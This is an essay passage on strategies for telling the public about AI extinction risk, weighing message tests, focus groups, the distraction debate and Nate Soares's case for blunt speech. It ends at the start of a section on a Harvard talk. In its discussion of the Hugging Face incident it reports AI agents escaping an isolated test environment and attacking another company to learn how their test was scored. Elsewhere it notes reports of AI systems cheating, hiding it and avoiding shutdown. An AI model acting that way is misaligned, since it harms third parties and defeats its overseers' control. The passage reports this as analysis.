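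It is hard to tell from polls about extinction whether COVID-19 has raised or lowered overall support for preparedness. Few Americans in the April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll chose a pandemic as the most likely cause of extinction, so living through COVID-19 had evidently not made disease the obvious answer. But people can think a pandemic is unlikely to end humanity and still want the government to stockpile masks, and a single poll taken after 2020 can't show how opinion changed.

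### AI as a help to attackers

Many speakers combine Nanda's two claims by warning that AI could help people make biological weapons. The listener only has to imagine a malicious person with a better tool, not a machine with goals of its own. Critics suspect that some speakers use this warning in place of their real worry, which is losing control of AI.

There is less direct evidence for this message than its popularity suggests. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work. It had 153 participants, used models from mid-2025 and found no significant difference on its main outcome. That counts against the claim that those models let an untrained person do the work of a biologist, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. If the researchers split the participants into two equal groups of about 76, the trial could easily have missed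 a true difference of ten percentage points. The models are also more than a year old.

In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic later wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's judgement of its own product, but it is compatible with the trial, because a tool may help a trained team a lot and a beginner only a little. As of October 2026, a speaker can fairly say that a leading developer believes one of its models would help capable attackers if it had no safeguards, but the claim that "AI lets anyone build a bioweapon" goes well beyond the evidence.

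Neither source supports a claim about extinction. An attacker who used AI to reproduce a known disease might cause a pandemic worse than COVID-19, but the argument that mass death would lead to extinction would still be weak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to such a claim in January 2026, when, according to The Straits Times, he argued that an AI more capable than any yet built could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. If he is right, there could be much less time to make rules than the decade or more that scientists expected. His argument concerns a future AI and an organism nobody has made, so no trial can yet test it. The U.S. Government policy leaves most purely computational biology unrestricted, but it directs the White House science office to convene a group to monitor what AI makes possible.

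## Starting from harms and incidents that people can already see

People can remember a pandemic but not an AI catastrophe, although they have now seen smaller harms from AI. Companies cite AI when they cut jobs, and families have sued a chatbot company over the deaths of teenagers. A speaker can start with proximate harms like these, which people already experience or expect soon, and bring up extinction later or not at all.

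*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, wrote it with three co-authors. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want governments to reduce the risk, but they think that telling the public about it directly doesn't work.

### The case for jobs and children

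They argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, lobbyists and officials largely decide the policy, and they expect this to favour the AI companies in the United States. They credit public campaigns with putting civil rights, climate and guns on the political agenda, and think AI needs the same pressure. In their view, warnings of extinction have already had a fair chance to create that pressure. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement attracted worldwide coverage, but no mass movement followed.

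They give three psychological reasons for this. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, so they may notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes stories about AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. And people engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

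Harms to jobs and children don't have these problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. In focus groups, people who talked about work often mentioned respect and being replaceable, as well as money.

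Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero for years, rose at the same time. The 2023 statement produced only a small peak in searches for "AI extinction". The researchers concede that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting political activity. People can also worry about extinction without searching for it.

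They would begin with two groups that are more politically active than most. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot but fear for their jobs. "World Guardians" are older and wealthier, and worry more about society than about themselves. The Seismic Foundation estimates that the two groups total about 51 million people in the five countries.

### How well the psychology holds up

Trippenbach and his co-authors call their use of psychology "inferential" because they have no experiments showing that these three mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. Some of the mechanisms are also better supported than others.

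The claim about death has the weakest support. It comes from terror management theory, which holds that people cling to their self-esteem and their culture's values when reminded that they will die. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death judged a critic of the United States more harshly. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, repeated the experiment at more than a dozen laboratories and couldn't reproduce the effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory dispute how the project handled its data.

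The claim also fits poorly with other evidence in the paper. A teenager's suicide is a reminder of death too, yet the authors say the public responded to Raine's story with extraordinary interest. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised people. They attribute its effect to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering bombed cities. That may be right, but it suggests that an audience will face mass death if the danger is familiar.

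Poor intuition for exponential growth is much better established. Experiments have found it since the 1970s, even in highly educated people who know about the bias. But it only makes stories in which AI speeds up its own progress harder to believe. Nanda's claim covers a whole lifetime and doesn't need a sudden acceleration.

The third mechanism, the self-reference effect, is also well supported, but it is a finding about memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves. It doesn't follow that they will care more about a policy or act on it.

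*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, suggests another reason not to open with extinction. Stories that move people to act need someone to rescue, and extinction leaves no survivors. This is plausible but also untested, so the case against opening with extinction has to rest mainly on tests of actual messages.

### What the message tests measured

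Trippenbach's team ran one such test on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

In this method, called MaxDiff, each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A respondent saw each message about three times on average. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling much more often than as least compelling. Ordinary rating scales don't separate messages as clearly, because people can give them all high marks.

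Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, followed by children. The three messages about children scored very similarly, which suggests the subject mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test ranked the 18 messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether all of them would move people or none would. The messages about existential risk could be useful despite ranking below those about jobs. The test also didn't measure belief, and someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone could still find a message about jobs more compelling. It didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician.

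Three messages are also a small sample of what a speaker could say about extinction. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The extinction messages could have been unusually weak too. Extinction's low ranking across most groups doesn't rule this out, because every group saw the same three messages.

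People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw a political remedy. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A compelling message about jobs can therefore lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representative.

A climate experiment shows that people's stated preferences can differ widely from their behaviour. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes a social media campaign that Shreedhar designed and evaluated with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but when the campaign tested its advertisements on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told them what to do worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. The subject was different and clicking on an advertisement is a small step, but the result is a reason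 not to treat a MaxDiff ranking as a forecast of action.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about AI harms, then said how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this figure doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

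Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries. That is fairly good evidence against opening a public campaign with it. The results are less consistent on what should replace it. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but scored little more than half as much as environmental harms in the British one. The theme of children did well in the American test, but the British category of relationship harms wasn't specifically about children.

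The forum post finds the same pattern in protests. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing takes less effort than marching, and a data centre can directly affect its neighbours' water and electricity bills.

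### Moving from present harms to future ones

Both tests compared the themes against each other, but a speaker can also present them in sequence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen to a script.

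The sequence that worked best had four stages:

1. Problems people have now: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. Specific government measures.

Engagious had expected that a speaker who talked about familiar problems first would earn enough trust to raise catastrophic risks. In the July round, this wasn't enough. The script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make future catastrophes credible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't say why, though suspicion of the executives' motives may have played a part.

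For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both liberals and conservatives. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that earlier groups had seen as fearmongering seemed plausible to them.

The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Either change could have made listeners more receptive to what came next. Focus groups are also too small to show how a population would respond, and Engagious doesn't report the size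 of its groups or their dial scores. A proper test would randomly assign a large number of people to scripts that differed only in whether they mentioned the incident.

Participants responded to the science-fiction remark by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, apparently to understand the danger. Trippenbach warns that such films can make an AI takeover seem like something for superhero villains. The responses in the August groups suggest that the resemblance to science fiction does less harm once listeners have heard about a real event.

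Engagious also tried an optimistic script about AI. Participants doubted its claims about health, food and the economy, and didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem. Engagious calls the script's arguments weak, so a skilled opponent might make a more persuasive case.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows about extinction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

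The incident is good evidence for one part of Nanda's argument, that AI systems find unexpected ways to reach their goals. The agents broke into another organisation's computers just to get information about a test. They also cooperated on a large scale, although their developer had meant to keep them apart.

But the agents weren't trying to hurt anyone, and nothing in the incident suggests that they could have killed people or survived a determined effort to shut them down. The attack also supports opposite conclusions about the future, since one person may conclude that developers can't control their systems and another that failures show up early, while they are still small enough to fix.

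How much the incident should change someone's estimate depends on how likely they think the argument's other steps are. The listener who gives each of four steps a one-in-three chance starts with an estimate of about 1.2%. If the incident removes all doubt about one step, that AI systems will pursue goals in ways their makers don't want, the estimate rises to 3.7%. A listener who gave each step a one-in-ten chance would go from 0.01% to 0.1%, still a tenth of Nanda's minimum. One incident can't raise the estimate more than this, because it is little evidence of whether AI will become far more capable than people or whether it could kill all of them.

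A speaker who uses the incident should therefore present it as an example of lost control and explain separately how losing control could lead to extinction. Listeners who go straight from the incident to extinction have been frightened by the story without hearing the argument that connects them.

### The dispute over distraction

Some people who work on present harms don't want speakers to reach the later stages of such a sequence at all because, like Emily Bender, they see talk of extinction as a distraction. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called the talk a diversion, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and loss of privacy. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's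 most successful strategy* argues that executives in other industries respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives point to a possible future catastrophe.

*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how people discuss risk in public, answers the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so has no drawbacks.

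#### What the argument assumes

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the critics' argument that talk of existential risk takes attention from present harms through four combined effects. On this reconstruction, such talk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

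Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment has soared. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Executives were far from the only people to sign the 2023 statement.

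This shows only that the critics haven't proved their case; they may still be right. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

#### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. Its three survey experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

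Participants in the three main groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated various outcomes. The table shows how the existential-risk group's ratings differed from the control group's.

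| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. Only one figure suggests that existential risks distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The other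 ratings of immediate harms went up slightly or barely changed.

A speaker who mentions extinction therefore has little reason to fear that listeners will stop caring about biased algorithms or lost jobs. But the experiments couldn't test the whole complaint. Participants could rate every danger as serious, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the findings are evidence against individuals being distracted, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

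A committee of Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. To find out whether such fears distract governments, researchers would have to track budgets, hearings and laws over time, and separate the effect of talk about extinction from everything else that changed after ChatGPT appeared.

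The two kinds of danger may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse. A country flooded with false information, for example, might handle a nuclear crisis badly. If so, reducing some present harms would also reduce the risk of extinction. But the paper calls itself a first step and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

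### Whether concern about jobs makes extinction less likely

People who worry mainly about extinction have to consider that a campaign about jobs and children could persuade governments to act, but the resulting laws might do nothing about an AI system that its makers can't control.

Trippenbach and his co-authors think the laws could help, because some remedies for small harms also suit large ones. Public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead governments to require safety tests before release, independent audits, clear legal liability, and protection for whistleblowers. Once these exist, governments could extend them to catastrophic risks. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting environmental agenda. They admit that the process could instead end with age limits on chatbots or other symbolic bans, which would calm the public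 without building any capacity to govern AI.

How well this works probably depends on the harm.

| What people see | Remedies it most directly suggests | Likely effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining, income support, a public share in AI companies' profits | Little, unless the measures slow AI development |
| Chatbots harming children | Age limits, parental controls, safety tests, legal liability | None from age limits; some from tests that also cover dangerous abilities |
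| Data centres raising bills | Local vetoes, limits on water and power use | Uncertain: fewer data centres, or the same number elsewhere |
| AI agents escaping a test | Secure test environments, incident reports, outside inspection | Direct, if loss of control is the main danger |

Messages about jobs did best in the American test, but job losses have the weakest connection to extinction. A government can compensate every displaced worker and still leave the most capable systems untested. Some remedies might even increase the pressure to build those systems. According to the forum post, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both proposed in June 2026 that the public should own part of the AI companies. Such a stake might give voters a say in how the companies are run, but it would also give them a financial reason to want fast growth.

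Fear of unemployment could still lead people to support slowing AI down, and for a while they would agree on that policy with people worried about extinction. But if a long pause ended the investment boom and caused a recession, workers who had joined the campaign to protect their jobs would have good reason to leave it.

The incident at Hugging Face is a better starting point in this respect. Unlike most proximate harms, an escape from a test would have some of the same causes as a loss of control that ends in extinction, so a law that makes such escapes less likely may also make that loss of control less likely.

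Narrow concerns have produced broad laws before. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how the death of Molly Russell, a British girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped to bring about the Online Safety Act. Ministers have since added new offences, and the Act now covers AI chatbots. In the United States, California passed a privacy law after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and about 20 states have copied it. These examples show that laws can spread and grow, but both laws grew to cover more harms of roughly the same kind. The step from protecting children online to controlling superhuman AI is much larger, and the post calls it the least proven part of the argument.

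Local campaigns may also never unite. A writer from Social Change Lab observed in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests against AI remained "disparate and localized". Some were over the wrongful arrest of a Detroit man after facial recognition misidentified him. By 2026, more than 800 American community groups were fighting data centres, according to the forum post. Most wanted to protect their water, electricity bills or landscape, and a group that wins has little reason to start campaigning about the testing of advanced AI.

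In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, that requires the leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Anger about chatbots may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI in general, but SB 53 addressed catastrophic risk from the start. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. A message that does poorly with the public may therefore still persuade legislators, who have more time to hear the argument.

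Speakers may be able to start from harms people already see and still build support for policies that help against extinction risk. In the July round, Engagious found that participants supported all six of its proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Three would bear directly on a system that escaped control: government testing for risks, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The others were stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", though some men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

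The most encouraging evidence for starting with visible harms comes from focus groups, although their members had also heard about catastrophic risks. It suggests that a speaker can open with harms to children or job losses and still ask for independent testing, as long as the tests cover loss of control as well as harm to users. However, people in a focus group can agree to a proposal without giving anything up, and AI still ranks low among the problems people want governments to solve. A speaker who never mentions extinction also has to consider whether leaving it out is candid. People who have heard only about jobs may see no reason to keep the testing rules if the jobs come back.

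## Stating the danger plainly, without softening it

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people who fear AI will kill everyone should say so from the start, even to politicians. He wrote it for people who already share his worry, and he thought many of them, especially in Washington, were "far too cowardly" in how they talked about it.

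He was criticising what they said, not their manners, and he accepts that arrogance annoys people. A speaker should first name what he thinks the real problem is. He can then tell a senator that there is no need to agree, offer to go through the evidence another time, and work with him wherever their interests overlap.

### Why he distrusts palatable substitutes

Soares observes that people are good at reading social cues. Listeners will tend to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and they are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker does.

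Speakers who are embarrassed to mention extinction often talk about a smaller danger instead. Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought the process could start in as little as three years.

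Soares thinks that warning about a more palatable danger instead of extinction still has drawbacks. It takes time away from discussing loss of control if the conversation is about bioweapons. A legislator who has begun to worry about superintelligence may conclude that the experts aren't worried about it. The speaker can also lose allies, because people who agree about extinction may disagree about the smaller issue. Listeners may sense that the stated concern isn't the real one, and a speaker who returns a year later to warn that everyone may die will have less credibility.

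Soares suspects that many people confuse their own discomfort with their audience's. He also thinks that someone who raises extinction while signalling that the idea is weird hasn't given it a fair test. That is reasonable, but it makes his advice hard to refute, because he can blame any failure on the speaker's embarrassment.

A former member of PauseAI, the group that campaigns on extinction risk, supported him in the comments. The commenter had expected people who joined for other reasons to gradually start worrying about extinction. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. After about a year, the commenter concluded that PauseAI should put extinction at the centre of everything it did.

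The message tests in which extinction came last asked people which messages they found compelling or would act on, while PauseAI was asking artists to join a campaign to pause AI, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An artist may care a lot about copyright but have no interest in a pause. Soares was also mainly advising people who meet officials. Officials have more time to hear an argument than someone scrolling past an advertisement, so his advice could be right for a private meeting but wrong for a mass campaign.

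### Sentences that pass his test and sentences that fail

Soares suggests that speakers ask themselves whether they have said what they think the central problem is and how bad they think it is. They don't have to frighten the listener as much as possible.

| What the speaker says | Soares's verdict | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| The race to superintelligence is absurdly risky, and humanity shouldn't be running it | Courageous | The speaker opposes the race |
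| This is no tiny risk; I think it is your likeliest cause of death | Courageous | The speaker's estimate is high |
| Every AI company should ideally shut down, but I'm building it because I'd do it better than my rivals | Courageous as a statement, though perhaps not as an action | The speaker would prefer a general halt |
| We all agree that AI shouldn't help terrorists make bioweapons | Cowardly, if the speaker mainly fears superintelligence | Nothing about superintelligence |
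| Even if the chance is tiny, the consequences would be huge | Cowardly, if the speaker thinks the danger is substantial | The speaker apparently thinks the chance may be tiny |
| In unlikely, extreme cases these companies endanger civilisation, so they should manage those risks | Cowardly, if the speaker thinks the danger is substantial | The speaker thinks disaster is improbable |

He thinks the "even if the chance is tiny" argument does "a bunch of damage" because it hides what the speaker believes and sounds like Pascal's mugging. He also dislikes the word "risks" when the speaker expects disaster. If a car is hurtling towards a cliff, he says, a passenger should shout "stop" rather than propose discussing "gravity risks".

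One reader noticed that the courageous examples use "I", while the cowardly ones tell listeners what they already agree with or ought to care about. A speaker who says "I think this will probably kill us" leaves listeners free to disagree. Saying "We can all agree" pressures them, even though the claim is milder.

A speaker can honestly tell a typical American that AI is their most likely cause of death only if the speaker puts the chance of that death above roughly 17%. Heart disease causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States. If AI had a 17% chance of killing an American, heart disease would account for a fifth of the remaining 83%, which is also about 17%.

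### The book that put the advice into practice

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's first part explains why, the second tells a story of how it might happen, and the third calls for an international halt. They neither ask readers to act on a small probability nor start with lost jobs or biased algorithms.

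Soares treated the book's advance endorsements as evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The two also reached people through distant personal connections, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, geneticist George Church and actor Stephen Fry. Most people in that group gave solid endorsements.

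Other groups were less forthcoming. Few of the celebrities who received cold emails replied, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some officials praised the book in private, but when Soares wrote, no member of Congress who had praised it was willing to endorse it publicly. This suggests that politicians were ready to listen to the argument but still thought that being associated with it would hurt them.

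A reader who recommended the post to others found the endorsements only moderately convincing, because publishers look for the strongest quotations rather than a representative sample. Someone involved with the book replied in the comments that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the team had picked only the best. That is a fair point, but someone can endorse a book because they think its subject deserves discussion. One commenter had ordered a copy despite believing that the title was false.

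The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and press reviews ranged from alarmed to scornful. Some specialists who rejected its certainty still welcomed it. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, thought the book's main claims were overconfident and warned about the downsides of shutting down AI development. But he called it a "much-needed missing piece" because he thought people weren't yet worried enough. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, liked the first two parts far more than he had expected.

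### Confident is not the same as obvious

Shlegeris had also raised the best-developed objection to Soares's post. He agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, is an ideologue, or doesn't realise how many people disagree. They also can't say "actually, that's not obvious to me" without seeming rude.

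His alternative is to state the worry plainly while showing which parts are harder to accept. When he talks about AI, for example, he signals that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to believe than the claim that an AI might want to take what people have. He admitted that he once got this wrong in a talk, which a listener criticised for treating strange beliefs as obvious.

Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe, and said he didn't want anyone to feign certainty. He also revised his original advice to share concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible", which remains in the audio edition published under his username, So8res. In the new text, he tells speakers to remember how straightforward, sensible and widely supported the main points are. This is better advice because it concerns the speaker's own attitude and assumes less about the listener's.

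### Whether someone at 25% can talk like someone at 90%

Soares explained that he had mainly been thinking of experts who spend their time arguing with one another. Some think AI has about a 25% chance of killing everyone, others more than 90%. When an official asks how bad things look, such an expert may give a hesitant answer about the number and forget to mention what both camps agree on. Soares thinks experts should start with that shared belief, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

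Shlegeris doubted that this happened often and didn't know anyone who spoke timidly to officials for that reason. Another participant suggested that people sound uncertain mostly because they fear their real position is unpalatable. That would support Soares's broader complaint, even if he was wrong about the cause.

One commenter also objected that someone who puts the risk at 25% can see many futures in which a movement to stop AI makes things much worse, so they can't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop they want. The commenter compared this with Iranian leftists who campaigned to end the Shah's rule and then had no control over what replaced it.

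The arithmetic supports the objection. If the risk is 90%, a badly designed halt can raise it by at most ten percentage points, while a good one could lower it greatly. If the risk is 25%, a halt that lets a more reckless developer take the lead could double it. So two people can agree that the present situation is unacceptable but disagree about whether stopping is good advice.

Someone else in the discussion proposed a compromise. Many worried people privately wish the race would end but fear a harmful halt, so they tell outsiders that development should continue with safeguards and never mention the wish. The commenter who had made the comparison with Iran admitted to sometimes doing this, and planned to say more consistently that people obviously shouldn't be racing to develop AI. But the commenter resisted calling the danger unacceptable by "normal standards of risk management", because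 there is no normal standard for the future of humanity. The same objection applies to comparing AI with bridges and aircraft.

### Would a blunter bill have done better?

The argument became more concrete with SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. This understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm.

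Soares had advised people drafting the bill to say much more explicitly that AI threatens extinction, and to include tougher rules. A friend who had helped to write it took the veto as proof that Soares was wrong, since even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put up "artificial roadblocks" in the race with China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares thought this understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for much more than annual reports.

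He conceded that these events couldn't settle the argument, since he and the friend had each found support in them for what they already believed. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept, but wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. Success in 2025 doesn't show that the same approach would have worked in 2023.

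A critic in the comments thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and had fewer supporters. The critic couldn't think of anyone who would have switched sides to support it, certainly not the companies and investors who had lobbied against the actual bill. The critic also thought the actual bill would have reduced the danger of an AI takeover, though it fell well short of what was needed.

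Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that described extinction as a looming danger that scientists and industry leaders had warned about, with provisions designed to prevent it, rather than SB 1047 with a few extra restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have altered his memory. He thought SB 1047 did harm by implying that annual reports could largely solve the problem.

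In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires less of developers, and this supports his friend's view of what can pass. It doesn't refute Soares, because he was judging a bill partly by what politicians believe after debating it. Someone who follows his advice risks losing votes in the hope of winning a larger argument later, and nobody has measured how often this works.

### Who or what changed minds in Washington

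The same critic thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. If so, Soares was wrong to credit courage for the change, and the speakers who were cautious earlier may have been right.

Soares agreed that the mood changed markedly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model in early 2025. But he had begun meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their response was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. The dinner with the elected official also took place before DeepSeek's release. He thought reports of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, had done at least as much to change the mood as advances in ability. He also credited the people, especially the blunt ones, who had spent two years showing such results to members of Congress.

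Another commenter, who had worked on a policy report written mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The commenter said that pushing too hard was counterproductive then but no longer was by 2025, mostly because of *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay that many people in government had read. This account supports Soares's advice for 2025 and his friend's caution about 2023.

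Individual politicians' reactions are hard to interpret, and they are a weak test if both a dismissive question and a worried answer count as progress. When Cruz asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, some of Soares's friends thought it a bad sign. Soares thought it a good one because Cruz was at least considering the danger. When Vance was asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, he said he didn't know because China might not pause too. Soares welcomed that answer as well.

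### Whether plain speaking includes condemnation

Some readers wanted to go further than Soares. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that if campaigners say AI companies are risking everyone's children but won't call the people responsible evil, the public will conclude that they don't mean it. Others preferred to say that AI company staff were taking part in an atrocity, which condemns the work without judging each person's character. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people who used them.

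Soares, who was moderating, allowed discussion of whether it is cowardly to see something as evil and not call it that, but he discouraged a general argument about whether AI company employees are evil. The distinction is useful because a speaker can say exactly how likely extinction is without judging anyone's character. Adding a moral verdict gives listeners a second claim to reject and may antagonise employees who could otherwise become whistleblowers.

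### What happened at one talk

Soares presented the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026, which gave him a chance to measure the effect of speaking plainly. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes answering questions from Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

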